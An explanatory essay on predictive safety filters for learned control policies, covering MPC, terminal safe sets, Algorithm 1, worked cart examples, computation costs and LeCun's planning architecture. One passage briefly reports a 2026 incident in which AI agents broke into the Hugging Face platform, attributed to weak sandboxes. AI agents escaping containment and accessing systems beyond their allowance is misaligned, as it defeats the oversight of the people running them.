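# Model predictive safety filters as a return to online planning

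## Online planning, fast policies and hard constraints

A predictive safety filter is software that sits between a controller and the machine it steers, such as a car, drone or robot arm. At every step, the controller proposes an action, and the filter searches for a plan that begins with this action and keeps the machine within its limits. If it finds one, it passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the nearest action for which such a plan exists. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that safety filters in general work with any controller, whether it was designed by hand, learned from data, or is a human operator.

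Predictive safety filters grew out of model predictive control, which plans ahead at every step and respects strict limits but can be slow. Engineers sometimes replace such a planner with a neural network, which is fast but gives no assurance that the limits will be respected. The filter restores that assurance by planning at every step again.

### Planning at every step

Online planning means searching over future actions at each decision while the system runs. Its standard form in engineering is model predictive control (MPC). MPC uses a model f that predicts the next state from the current state x and input u, written x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)). For a car, the state might include position and speed, and the input might include steering and braking. The designer also chooses a horizon N, which is the number of future steps a plan covers, and a cost function ℓ(x, u), which is low when the machine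 does its task well. Engineers write the constraints as g(x, u) ≤ 0. For the car, these might include staying on the road and within the motor's torque limit.

At each step the controller measures the state x(k) and solves this problem:

- minimize ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) over the inputs u₀, …, u_{N−1},
- subject to x₀ = x(k), x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i) and g(x_i, u_i) ≤ 0 for every step i of the plan.

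It then applies only the first input, u₀, discards the rest of the plan, measures the new state and solves the problem again. It does this because a real machine never follows its prediction exactly, and planning again from a new measurement corrects for the difference.

With a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear limits, the problem is a quadratic program, which solvers handle quickly and reliably. If the dynamics are nonlinear, the method is called nonlinear MPC (NMPC) and the problem is generally nonconvex. The solver then repeatedly improves a trial sequence, and the number of iterations varies from state to state. If a robot acts a hundred times a second, its solver has ten milliseconds to solve each problem.

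### Hard constraints and penalties

The limits in the problem above are hard constraints, which means they must hold at every step. A sequence that breaks one of them is not a solution, however low its cost.

A penalty instead lets the optimizer break the limit, but any violation increases the cost function. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form. The designer relaxes the limit to g(x, u) ≤ ε, where ε ≥ 0 is the permitted violation, and adds λ₁‖ε‖₁ + λ₂‖ε‖₂² to the cost function.

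Suppose a delivery robot gains 12 points for each metre it cuts into a forbidden strip. With a linear penalty of 10 points per metre, it cuts across the whole strip. With a linear penalty above 12 points per metre, it stays out. A purely quadratic penalty never keeps it out completely. When the quadratic weight λ₂ is 60, the best route runs 10 centimetres into the strip, and when λ₂ is 600, it still runs one centimetre in. This is why the penalty includes a linear term, with weight λ₁. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, a large enough λ₁ makes the penalty exact, so the optimizer violates a limit only when no plan could have respected it. However, planning problems for nonlinear machines are seldom convex.

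Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward, often uses an even weaker condition, a limit on the expected total of safety costs, E[Σ c(x, u)] ≤ d. If a crash has a cost of 1 and d is 0.001, a policy that crashes once in a thousand runs satisfies the condition. This may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that nudges boxes, but it is not a hard constraint.

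### States that are already lost

A machine can satisfy every constraint now and still be unable to satisfy them later. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 25 metres. At 15 metres from the wall, the car still satisfies the constraint "do not hit the wall", but no input can prevent a collision. Even under full braking, it hits the wall at about 12.6 metres per second.

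Wabersich and colleagues illustrate this with a car taking a bend. If the steering angle is wrong for a fraction of a second, the car is still on the track but may no longer be able to avoid leaving it.

The set of states that satisfy the constraints is therefore larger than the set of safe states. Engineers look for a control invariant set inside the constraints, in which every state has at least one permitted input that leads to another state in the set. For the car and the wall, this is the set of states whose distance to the wall is at least v²/2a. Full braking shortens the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by the same amount, so a car that starts in the set can stay in it.

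A planner with a short horizon can miss this. If the car is 25 metres from the wall and the planner looks half a second ahead, holding the speed violates no constraint within the plan, but the plan ends at 15 metres, where the car can no longer avoid a crash. MPC designers commonly prevent this by requiring the plan to end in a terminal safe set, a set of states from which a known simple controller can keep the machine safe forever. With that condition, the planner has to start braking at once. The guarantee still depends on the model's accuracy, since the plan satisfies the constraints only in prediction.

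### Fast policies

A fast policy is a learned function, usually a neural network, that maps the current state to an action without searching. Engineers commonly train one by imitation or reinforcement learning. In imitation, they run the planner offline on many states, record the first input it chooses in each, and fit the network to these pairs. Reinforcement learning needs no planner. The program tries actions, mostly in a simulator, and adjusts the network towards those that earn more reward. This method needs little prior knowledge of the dynamics but, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, a lot of data.

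Either way, the computationally intensive search happens once, in training, before the machine runs, and each later decision takes a single evaluation of the network. Researchers call this amortization. A small network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output needs about 4,400 multiplications per decision, whether the state is easy or hard.

This change loses the guarantee, because training lowers the average error over the states in the data, which does not ensure a small error in any single state. Errors tend to matter most where the planner is most useful. An optimal plan often runs along a limit, because the cost is lowest there, and a small deviation to the wrong side violates the limit. Suppose the planner in the earlier example brakes at the last safe moment, 25 metres from the wall, and the network imitates it with a delay of a twentieth of a second. The car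 then brakes at 24 metres and hits the wall at 4 metres per second. This barely raises the training error, which averages one slightly late action with thousands of good ones. Errors also compound, since a wrong action leads to a state that the planner would have avoided and for which the data may hold no example.

Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees that each family of methods offers. For model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the dynamics, they write "none intrinsic". For networks that imitate MPC, they name approximation error as the obstacle, so satisfying the constraints depends on an extra measure, such as a safety margin wide enough to absorb the error or a step that projects the network's output back onto permitted actions. More training makes violations rarer. A million test runs without a violation would show that violations are very rare, which is enough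 for many machines, but would not guarantee that every action satisfies the constraints.

### LeCun's two modes

The same trade of planning for speed appears in Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a proposal for AI systems in general. His proposed agent can act in two modes, which he compares to the slow and fast thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described.

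Mode-2 is the deliberate mode. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and an actor module proposes a sequence of actions. A world model, the learned counterpart of the function f above, predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module adds up how bad they are. The actor changes the sequence to lower this total, for instance by following the gradient of the cost back through the model. It then carries out the first action or the first few and repeats the process. LeCun says this is essentially MPC, except that the world model and the cost function are learned.

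Mode-1 is reactive, with a policy module turning the state directly into an action. LeCun wants it because he considers Mode-2 "onerous". The agent has a single world model, which can serve only one task at a time, whereas several policy modules can run side by side. To train a policy module, the agent plans in Mode-2, keeps the optimal actions, and adjusts the module until its output is close to them. LeCun calls this amortized inference, and adds that the policy can also supply a first guess for Mode-2 planning.

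In the 2022 paper, the intrinsic cost keeps such an agent within bounds. This part of the cost module penalizes things like excessive force or dangerous heat, and LeCun wants it immutable so that learning cannot make the agent drift towards bad behaviour. In his later talks he speaks of guardrails. The slides for *World Models*, his lecture at Brown University (LeCun, 2026), describe actions that the system finds by search "subject to safety guardrails".

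"Subject to" implies hard constraints, but the architecture described so far has only costs. In the paper, the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of terms, and another module, the configurator, sets the weights for each task, so the weights can change even if the terms are immutable. The Brown slides also draw "guardrail costs" next to a "task cost". Such costs are penalties in the sense explained above. The result that a steep penalty works as well as a constraint holds for convex problems, and planning through a neural network is generally not convex. The paper's basic planning loop also doesn't require a plan to end in a terminal safe set. It uses a critic, a trained module that estimates future cost, to evaluate what comes after the horizon. Someone could still build the same planner with true constraints.

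LeCun presented this approach as a route to "steerable and safe" systems in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard. According to Digital Watch's report *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said at a session in July 2025 that objectives and guardrails would make AI systems "safe by construction", much as engineering makes jetliners safe. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, objected that aviation is heavily regulated and AI hardly at all. LeCun also granted in that session that designing guardrails which reliably rule out dangerous actions is "not a solved problem". *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a published reply to the 2022 paper, argues that the difficulty lies in the intrinsic cost itself and that the whole safety claim depends on solving it.

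In October 2026, LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that incidents such as the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents are "totally preventable". He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that better system architecture and safety engineering can control the risks, as 金融界 reported in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). He remains confident, but a sandbox failure occurs outside the agent, so it is no evidence for or against guardrails inside the agent's planner.

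The claim also fits Mode-2 better than Mode-1, because the guardrail costs enter every decision in Mode-2, whereas Mode-1 chooses actions without using the world model or the cost. A skill compiled into a Mode-1 policy therefore reflects the guardrails only as far as training reproduced the planner's choices. At Brown, LeCun advised abandoning reinforcement learning in favour of MPC, except in a corrective role. But a policy that imitates MPC has the same weakness, and a predictive safety filter is one way to fix it.

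Closing it takes computing time, and the amount determines whether the fast policy was worth training. The share of the policy's time savings given back is the time the filter adds at each step divided by the time the policy saves relative to the planner. If this share reaches one, the machine is as slow as it was with the planner.

The need for a filter is a good argument for LeCun's preference for planning at run time if a trained policy can keep hard constraints only with a planner running beside it. The argument is much weaker if a quick check of a proposed plan would be enough, or a safety certificate, which is a function or set computed in advance that identifies safe states or actions. Someone would still have to work out the consequences of actions, but they could do most of it before the machine is switched on.

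## How a predictive safety filter corrects an action

A predictive safety filter does most of its computation while the machine runs. Beforehand, an engineer prepares only a model of the machine, a list of its limits and a terminal safe set.

In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed the filter so that a reinforcement learning program could practise on a real machine without violating the machine's limits. They developed the paper into *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, which *Automatica* published in 2021. Both versions begin with a nominal filter, which assumes the model predicts the machine exactly. The full filter also tightens the limits to allow for model error.

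### The planning problem

At step k, the policy proposes an input, which Wabersich and Zeilinger write as u_L. The filter takes the current state x(k) and solves this problem:

- minimize ‖u_L − u₀‖ over the inputs u₀, …, u_{N−1},
- subject to x₀ = x(k), x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i) and g(x_i, u_i) ≤ 0 for every step i of the plan,
- and subject to x_N ∈ S, where S is the terminal safe set.

The filter then applies u₀, the first input of the plan. The distance between u₀ and the proposed input u_L is ‖u_L − u₀‖. If some plan begins with u_L, this distance is zero. Otherwise, u₀ is the nearest input to u_L with which a plan can begin. For a machine with several inputs, the engineer has to define "nearest", for instance by deciding how much extra braking counts as much as a given change in steering.

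The model may be exact only for some states and inputs, so the nominal filter also requires every step of the plan to stay among them. This constraint is a limit on x_i and u_i, so g can include it.

Only the first input appears in the objective. The filter chooses the other N − 1 inputs to verify that the machine could still reach S after the first one, without regard to what the policy would do. It does not need to predict the policy's next action, because it can correct that action too. The filter therefore works equally well with a policy that is badly trained or keeps changing. Wabersich and Zeilinger treat the filter and the machine together as a new "safe system", to which a learning program can send any input, so the program faces a task without constraints.

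The terminal safe set S comes with a terminal controller, a simple controller that keeps the machine safe once it reaches S. S might contain the states in which a drone hovers or a car stands still. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its engineers might choose a circle that it can keep flying. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest taking S from standard MPC methods, from the states near a stable resting state, or from expert knowledge of the machine.

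They used such expert knowledge in their own experiment, in which a program learned to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging down, at 0 degrees, to upright, at 180 degrees. The angle had to stay between −60 and 185 degrees, so the pendulum could hardly overshoot. For S, they chose the states within 30 degrees of hanging down and with a speed of at most 30 degrees per second. The terminal controller applied no torque. The plans covered 20 steps of 0.05 seconds each, so before every action on the way up, the filter had to find a way back down to S within one second. After eight practice runs, the program swung the pendulum upright without having violated a limit, whereas the learning policy did violate the limits without the filter. The program was still learning the model during these runs, so they used the full filter with the tightened limits.

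### A cart approaching a wall

A cart on a straight track is simple enough to work out by hand. It has a position p in metres and a speed v in metres per second, and the filter acts once per second. In each step, the position changes by the current speed and the speed changes by the input:

p' = p + v, v' = v + u, with |u| ≤ 1.

A wall stands at p = 10, so the constraint is p ≤ 10. The terminal safe set contains all states in which the cart is at rest before the wall, meaning v = 0 and p ≤ 10. The terminal controller applies u = 0, which leaves the cart where it is.

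Suppose the cart is at p = 2 with v = 3, and the policy proposes u = +1, its strongest acceleration. After one step the cart is at 5, whatever the input, because an input changes the speed first and the position only one step later. The proposed input raises the speed to 4 metres per second, so after two steps the cart is at 9. A check that looks only one or two steps ahead therefore finds no violation. But even if the cart brakes fully from the second step on, it is at 12 after three steps.

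Looking one step further does not solve the problem. A three-step check without a terminal condition rejects +1 but accepts u = 0, because full braking in the second step leaves the cart exactly at 10 after the third. The cart still has a speed of 1 there, so it reaches 11 in the fourth step.

With the terminal condition and a horizon of N = 4, the positions in the plan are:

- p₁ = 5
- p₂ = 8 + u₀
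- p₃ = 11 + 2u₀ + u₁
- p₄ = 14 + 3u₀ + 2u₁ + u₂

The final speed, v₄ = 3 + u₀ + u₁ + u₂ + u₃, has to be zero. The filter looks for the largest possible u₀, since that is closest to +1. Braking as hard as possible in the next two steps allows the largest u₀. With u₁ = u₂ = −1, the last position is 11 + 3u₀, which is at most 10 only if u₀ ≤ −1/3. The filter therefore returns u = −1/3. In the rest of the plan, the cart brakes fully for two steps and then applies −2/3. Its positions are 5, 7.67, 9.33 and 10, so it stops exactly at the wall.

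If the cart had started at p = 2 with v = 1, the filter would have accepted +1. The cart could then brake twice and stop at p = 6, which is enough to show that the action is safe, but it would not actually have to brake. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich and colleagues stress that the machine may move freely and need never enter the terminal set, as long as it remains able to enter it.

### Algorithm 1

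The planning problem has no solution in some states, so the filter also needs a rule for that case. Wabersich and Zeilinger give one in their Algorithm 1. The algorithm stores k̄, the last step at which it found a full-length plan.

- Line 1 takes the step number k, the state x(k) and the proposed input u_L(k).
- Line 2 tries to solve the planning problem with the full horizon N. If there is a solution, line 3 sets k̄ to k, and line 4 returns the first input of the plan.
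- If there is no solution, line 5 checks whether fewer than N steps have passed since k̄. If so, line 6 solves the problem again with the shorter horizon N − (k − k̄), and line 7 returns the first input of that plan.
- If N steps or more have passed, lines 8 and 9 hand over to the terminal controller.

Lines 10 and 11 only close the conditional and the function.

The horizon shortens so that each new plan has the same deadline as the last full plan. Suppose N is 20 and the filter last found a full plan at step 100. That plan reaches the terminal safe set by step 120. If the filter finds no full plan at step 101, it looks for a plan of 19 steps. If it still finds no full plan at step 102, it looks for one of 18 steps, and so on. When it finds a full plan again, the deadline resets to 20 steps from that point.

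Line 6 still minimizes the distance to the policy's proposal, so the policy has some influence on the action during the countdown. The range of actions to choose from narrows as the deadline approaches.

### Why a plan always remains

The algorithm works only if line 6 always has a solution. This follows from the plan that the filter found one step earlier.

Suppose that at step k the inputs u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} form a valid plan through the states x₀, x₁, …, x_N, and that the machine applies u₀. The model is exact, so the next state is x₁. From there, the tail of the plan, u₁, …, u_{N−1}, leads through the same states as before to x_N. Each of these steps satisfies g(x_i, u_i) ≤ 0, and x_N is in S, so the tail is a valid plan with N − 1 steps.

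The same argument applies to the plan of N − 1 steps, whether the filter follows the tail or finds a plan closer to the proposed action. A plan of N − 2 steps remains after the next action, then one of N − 3 steps, until the horizon is zero. At that point the machine is in S, where the terminal controller keeps it safe forever. Every state along the way satisfies the constraints, so the filter keeps the machine within its limits at all times.

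The safety guarantee holds only if the filter finds a plan from the machine's initial state. An engineer can meet this condition by switching the filter on while the machine is in the terminal safe set, for example while the cart is at rest.

If S is also invariant, meaning that the terminal controller never takes the machine out of S, the filter can add the input that the terminal controller would apply at x_N to the end of the tail. This input respects the limits and leads to another state in S, so the extended tail is a valid plan with the full N steps. A full plan now therefore implies a full plan at the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. Schoellig and colleagues state the filter's guarantee under the condition that S is invariant.

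The cart's terminal set is invariant because a cart at rest stays where it is under u = 0. After the filter applies −1/3, the cart is at position 5 with a speed of 2.67. The tail is −1, −1, −2/3, and the extended tail adds a 0. If the policy keeps proposing +1, the filter returns these four inputs in order, because no milder braking would stop the cart in time.

If the terminal set is invariant and the model is exact, the filter never reaches lines 5 to 9 of the algorithm. Wabersich and Zeilinger include those lines because they only require the terminal set to be safe, not invariant, so the machine may leave it again while the terminal controller is running. For example, when their pendulum is at 30 degrees and moving outwards at 30 degrees per second, it swings a degree or two further before turning back, which takes it out of the terminal set S but nowhere near a limit.

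Giving the cart a different terminal set shows what these lines do. S now contains the states with p ≤ 5 and v between 0 and 1, and the terminal controller brakes until the cart stops. This set is safe, because from p = 5 and v = 1 the cart stops at p = 6, but it is not invariant, because p = 6 lies outside it. The filter uses N = 2, and the cart starts at p = 1 with v = 2.

At step 0 the policy proposes u = 0. The filter accepts this because the cart can then brake once and arrive at p = 5 with v = 1. At step 1 the cart is at p = 3 with v = 2. Whatever it does, it will be at p = 6 or beyond after two more steps, so no full plan exists. The filter instead plans one step ahead (line 6) and finds the tail of the old plan, which is to brake now. At step 2 the cart is at p = 5 with v = 1. There is again no full plan, and two steps have passed, so the filter calls the terminal controller (line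 9), which brakes once more. The cart stops at p = 6, four metres from the wall.

The weaker condition on S makes the terminal set easier to choose, but the filter may override the policy in states where the machine is in no danger. With the original terminal set, "at rest before the wall", the same filter would not have stopped the cart so early.

### When the solver fails or runs late

The tail used in the proof can also serve as a backup plan, since the filter already has it in memory. If the solver delivers a new plan in time, the machine applies that plan's first input, and the filter stores the rest as the new backup. If not, the machine applies the next stored input. When the stored inputs run out, the terminal controller takes over.

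Algorithm 1 differs slightly, because line 6 starts a second optimization right after the first fails. But Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that the machine can also follow the earlier plan into the terminal set. The filter can then skip the second optimization, and gives up only the chance to stay closer to the policy's proposal.

If the cart's solver crashes just after the filter has returned −1/3, the stored inputs −1, −1 and −2/3 bring the cart to rest at the wall in three more seconds and the terminal controller keeps it there, both without further computing.

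Two kinds of solver mistake reduce the policy's control without violating the constraints. In a nonconvex problem, the solver may settle on a plan that is better than nearby plans but not the best overall, so the action is safe but further from the proposal than necessary. The solver may also wrongly report that no plan exists, in which case the machine unnecessarily follows the backup plan for a step. A mistake is dangerous when the solver returns a sequence that violates a limit and the filter accepts it. A solver that stops early may leave such a sequence, which the filter must not store as a plan.

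A plan that arrives late is useless even if it is complete, because its first input was meant for a moment that has passed and the machine has since done something else. The filter has to discard the plan and start again from the new state.

Even a solver that meets its deadline takes time. According to Wabersich and colleagues, the machine typically holds its previous input while the filter computes the next one. If the cart's solver took the full second, the cart would travel three metres before the correction took effect. The filter therefore has to plan from the state the cart will be in when the solver finishes, which it can predict from the input the cart is holding.

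The filter enforces only the limits that g describes. A car that stops on a motorway because its solver was slow still satisfies a constraint such as "do not hit the car in front". To protect the car from traffic behind as well, the engineer has to account for that traffic in the constraints or the terminal set. The same issue arises on a hillside road or a railway crossing, where standing still is not a safe final state.

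### What the filter shares with MPC

MPC with a terminal safe set has the same constraints as the filter but a different objective. MPC minimizes the cost of the whole plan, while the filter minimizes ‖u_L − u₀‖. Wabersich and Zeilinger call their filter an MPC variant.

Training a fast policy removes the search over sequences of N inputs at every decision. The filter brings back online planning by searching over the same kind of sequences at every decision, with the same model and constraints. The policy then determines only what the machine should achieve.

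Because the objective has changed, an engineer using the filter doesn't have to express the task as a cost function, as MPC requires. The engineer also doesn't have to meet the conditions that the usual proofs place on that function to show that the machine settles at its target. Wabersich and colleagues mention tasks where this helps, such as those with rewards that jump from one value to another or goals that a program can only measure by trying.

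The filter's plan also has a different purpose from a plan in MPC. In MPC, the machine should ideally do what the plan predicts, so the plan has to perform the task well. The filter's plan is a backup, and it can be much simpler than what the policy is trying to do. For example, a policy may be overtaking a lorry while every backup plan consists of braking and returning to the lane. In the pendulum experiment, every backup plan lowered the pendulum, although the task was to raise it.

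For the same reason, many plans are often equally good. Suppose the policy proposes −1 when the cart is at p = 2 with v = 3. With N = 4, the cart could then brake twice and stop at 8, or coast for one step, brake twice and stop at 10. Both plans begin with −1, so they score the same under the filter's objective. An MPC cost function would normally score one better than the other.

Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that a filter is generally easier to find than an optimal policy, because it only has to keep the machine safe. That is plausible for the design, but it does not make each computation small. They also write that solving the filter's problem online takes about as much effort as ordinary MPC. If a policy imitates an MPC planner with a 20-step horizon, and its filter also plans 20 steps ahead, the filter's problem has the same unknowns and constraints as the planner's. Their second simulated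 example, a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone), has 12 state variables and 4 inputs, so a 20-step plan for it contains 80 input values.

The filter can still need less computation than the planner if a shorter horizon is enough. A planner may need a long horizon to find a good route, while the filter's horizon only has to be long enough to find a safe way to stop.

### Choosing the horizon

A shorter plan has fewer unknowns and fewer constraints, which makes the problem cheaper to solve. But it also has to reach the terminal safe set sooner. For the cart at p = 2 with v = 3, and a policy that proposes +1, the filter returns the following:

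| Horizon N | Plan | Positions | Action returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | – | – |
| 3 | −1, −1, −1 | 5, 7, 8 | −1 |
| 4 | −1/3, −1, −1, −2/3 | 5, 7.67, 9.33, 10 | −1/3 |

With N = 3, the cart must brake fully at every step to lose its speed of 3 in three steps. This plan stops the cart at 8, two metres before the wall, so the filter brakes harder than necessary to avoid the wall. With N = 2, the cart cannot stop within the horizon, so the filter finds no plan. The cart is still safe, because it could brake and stop at 8.

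A horizon longer than 4 changes nothing in this state. The position after four steps is at least 11 + 3u₀ whatever inputs follow the first, so the first input cannot exceed −1/3.

Elsewhere on the track, the length of the horizon does make a difference. After the filter's first action, N − 1 steps remain in which to stop the cart, and each step can reduce the speed by at most 1. The filter therefore limits the cart's speed to N − 1. With N = 2, it holds the cart to 1 metre per second even if the wall is a kilometre away. To let the cart travel at 20 metres per second, the filter would have to plan 21 steps ahead. A filter with a short horizon is conservative in the sense that it blocks actions that would have been safe.

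If the terminal set is invariant, a longer horizon never makes the filter more conservative. The terminal controller can extend any plan of N steps to N + 1 steps without changing its first action, so a filter with a longer horizon accepts every action that a filter with a shorter one accepts.

Wabersich and colleagues illustrate the effect of horizon length with a pendulum that a motor balances upright. The angle must stay within 0.3 radians and the speed within 0.6 radians per second. Their terminal set, an ellipse around the upright position, covers a little under a quarter of the states within these limits. They compare the regions of states from which the filter finds a plan with horizons of 2, 5 and 20 steps. The region grows with the horizon and approaches the largest possible one, which contains every state from which some controller could keep the pendulum within its limits.

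They then applied full torque to one side and the other for six seconds, as a policy that ignores the limits might, and measured how much each of several safety filters changed this input in total. The predictive filter with 20 steps changed it the least, and the one with 2 steps changed it the most. The test covers a single simulated machine with two state variables, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other machines, but its direction is consistent with the argument above.

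An engineer can also make up for a short horizon with a larger terminal set. For the cart, the largest one contains every state from which full braking stops the cart without taking it past the wall. A cart with speed v travels v + (v − 1) + (v − 2) and so on, down to the last positive term, before it stops. With this terminal set and full braking as the terminal controller, the filter only has to plan one step ahead. It again returns −1/3 for the cart at p = 2 with v = 3, and the speed limit disappears. The largest safe set is harder to describe for a drone with 12 state variables, so the filter plans a path to a smaller one.

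## What solving the filter costs at each step

The length of the path to the terminal set determines much of the filter's computing time. The size of the model and the number of iterations the solver needs determine most of the rest.

### Where the time goes

If the model has n_x state variables and n_u inputs, a plan of N steps has N(n_x + n_u) unknowns, and the model adds N·n_x equations that link each state to the next. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables and 4 inputs, a 20-step plan has 320 unknowns and 240 equations. If every state variable and input has an upper and lower limit, the plan must also satisfy 640 limits.

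In each iteration, the solver improves the plan by solving a system of linear equations. For a general system with n unknowns, the work grows with n³, which is about 33 million for the quadrotor. In a planning problem, each state depends directly only on the state and input one step earlier, so nearly all entries in the system are zero. This lets a solver eliminate one step at a time, starting from the end of the plan, and the work then grows with N(n_x + n_u)³. For the quadrotor this is 20 × 16³, or about 82,000, which is 400 times less. If the horizon doubles, this work also doubles, while a solver that ignores the zeros does eight times as much work as before.

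A solver can also eliminate the states, because the inputs determine them. This leaves only 80 unknowns in the quadrotor's plan, but each input affects all later states, so the smaller system has few zeros and the work grows with (N·n_u)³. By this rough count, which leaves out the elimination itself, the method reduces the work only for quadrotor plans of fewer than eight steps.

The number of iterations depends on the type of solver. Interior-point solvers approach the limits gradually and typically need a few dozen iterations at most, almost regardless of the horizon. Active-set solvers start from a guess of which limits the plan will touch and revise it until it is right, so they finish quickly if the first guess is good but can take very long otherwise.

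With a linear model and a quadratic objective, a single run of such a solver gives the answer. With a nonlinear model, the solver approximates the model around a trial plan, solves the simplified problem, and repeats this around the improved plan. The total time is roughly

T ≈ K · N · (c_model + I · c_solve),

where K is the number of approximations and I the number of iterations for each. The time to evaluate the model and its derivatives for one step of the plan is c_model, and the time to eliminate one step is c_solve. For a linear model, K is 1 and c_model is close to zero, because the derivatives never change.

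Measurements in *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots* (Mamedov, Reiter and colleagues, 2022) fit this formula. They simulated a robot arm with three joints and two links that bend. Its equations take a lot of computation to evaluate because simple integration methods quickly diverge on them. Their planner took an average of 4.8, 9.5 and 19.0 milliseconds with horizons of 20, 40 and 80 steps, so the time about doubled each time the horizon doubled.

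Planning also took longer with a more detailed model of the arm. Mamedov and colleagues approximate each bending link by a chain of rigid segments. Two segments per link give 14 state variables, three give 18 and five give 26. Using three segments instead of two raised the planner's average computation time by 65%, and using five nearly tripled it, but the arm moved hardly any better.

### When a filter is cheaper than the planner

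Wabersich and Zeilinger estimate that solving the filter takes about as much computation as ordinary MPC. This holds if both use the same horizon and the same model. Engineers can reduce the computation time by shortening the horizon or simplifying the model.

Solve time is proportional to N, so a filter that plans 20 steps instead of 50 takes about 60% less time. The shorter horizon works only if the machine can reach its terminal set in 20 steps. A car that travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 3.75 seconds to stop, or 75 steps of 50 milliseconds. A planner that only follows the lane might need just 20 steps, in which case the filter would be slower than the planner and the share given back would exceed one. But that planner could not guarantee the car's safety. If its plans had to end at a standstill, it would also need 75 steps.

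The filter's model can be coarser than the planner's because it only has to predict whether the machine stays within its limits. In a revised version of their paper from 2023, Mamedov and colleagues gave the planner three segments per link and the filter only one, which reduces the state variables from 18 to 10. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler model for a simulated drifting car. The filter predicts only the car's distance from the path and heading error, and treats speed, sideslip and yaw rate as constant over the plan. A coarser model makes larger errors, so the filter needs wider safety margins.

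The filter's simpler objective has a limited effect on solve time, because the solver spends most of its time on the model and the constraints. Mamedov et al. and Zhou et al. both add small penalties on the plan after its first input, which help the solver choose between plans that begin with the same input.

Some policies propose several manoeuvres at once, which complicates the filter's objective. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a parking car whose policy proposes four routes. Correcting each route separately and choosing the best result would require solving four problems per step. Their filter solves only one, by combining the routes in a single objective that favours plans to which the policy assigns a high probability. It took less time than four solvers running in parallel.

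A warm start, in which the solver begins with the previous plan shifted by one step, reduces the number of iterations. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) shows that this doesn't require data-driven guesses. Its filter, which relies on a precomputed safety function, reuses the previous set of active limits, and this cut the number of solver calls by an order of magnitude. A planner can use a warm start too, so this gives the filter no particular advantage. The filter may even benefit less, because a policy can change its proposal abruptly and make the old plan a poor starting point.

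### Two measures of the cost

The share given back compares the filtered policy with the planner, and the slowdown compares it with the bare policy. If T is the computing time per decision, the two measures are:

- share given back = (T_filtered − T_policy) / (T_planner − T_policy)
- slowdown = T_filtered / T_policy

A filter's solve time can be small compared with the planner's but large compared with the policy's. Suppose a planner takes 100 milliseconds per decision, a policy takes 0.1, and the policy with its filter takes 10. The filter uses up only about 10% of the time saved by replacing the planner, but it makes the policy 100 times slower. An engineer who trained the policy because the planner was a little too slow can accept this, but one who needs a thousand decisions per second cannot.

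Researchers often report only how many times faster the filtered policy is than the planner. If it is s times faster, the filter gives back at most 1/s of the time the policy saved, because subtracting T_policy from the numerator and denominator of T_filtered/T_planner makes the fraction smaller. Readers can't calculate how much the filter slows the policy unless the researchers also report the policy's own time.

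### The flexible arm

Mamedov and colleagues trained a network to imitate a planner with a 50-step horizon. The task was to move the tip of a simulated arm to a target close to a wall. They let the network steer the arm, recorded what the planner would have done in the states the arm reached, and retrained the network on the enlarged dataset. The filter's horizon was 20 steps.

| Controller | Mean time (ms) | Slowest (ms) | Distance past the wall (cm) | Failed runs, 2.5 cm target |
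|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, N = 50 | 11.790 | 13.775 | 0 | 0% |
| Network alone | 0.091 | 0.095 | 4.46 | 5% |
| Network with filter | 3.619 | 7.304 | 0 | 5% |
| Planner, N = 20 | 4.807 | 6.334 | 0 | 100% |
| Planner, N = 40 | 9.540 | 11.679 | 0 | 0% |

On average, the filter used up 30% of the computation time the network had saved, and running the network with the filter took 40 times as long as running it alone. But the filter kept the tip out of the wall and the joints within their speed limits, which the network alone exceeded by up to 4 radians per second.

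The filtered network saved time mostly because its filter looked only 20 steps ahead. A planner with the same horizon took 4.8 milliseconds, only a third more than the filtered network. It also respected the limits, but it never brought the tip to within 2.5 centimetres of the target and kept it there, whereas the filtered network did so in 95% of runs. The filter could use a short horizon because the network had learned from a planner that looks 50 steps ahead. For a target radius of 10 centimetres, however, the 20-step planner did as well as the 50-step one, so there was little reason to train the network.

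The filtered network performed slightly worse than the planner it imitated. It took 5% longer to reach the 10-centimetre target, 8% longer for 5 centimetres and 17% longer for 2.5 centimetres. Its paths were at most 2% longer. The unfiltered network was 25% slower than the planner on the smallest target, so much of the filtered network's delay there seems to come from imitation errors.

In the 2023 version, Mamedov and colleagues report that the filtered network was more than eight times faster than the planner, so it took less than 12.5% of the planner's computation time. In 2022, the filtered network was only 3.3 times faster than a planner with two segments per link. Part of the improvement comes from a slower planner. Adding a third segment makes the planner 65% slower, which would raise the 2022 factor to about 5.4 without any change to the filter. The filter's coarser model can explain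 much of the rest.

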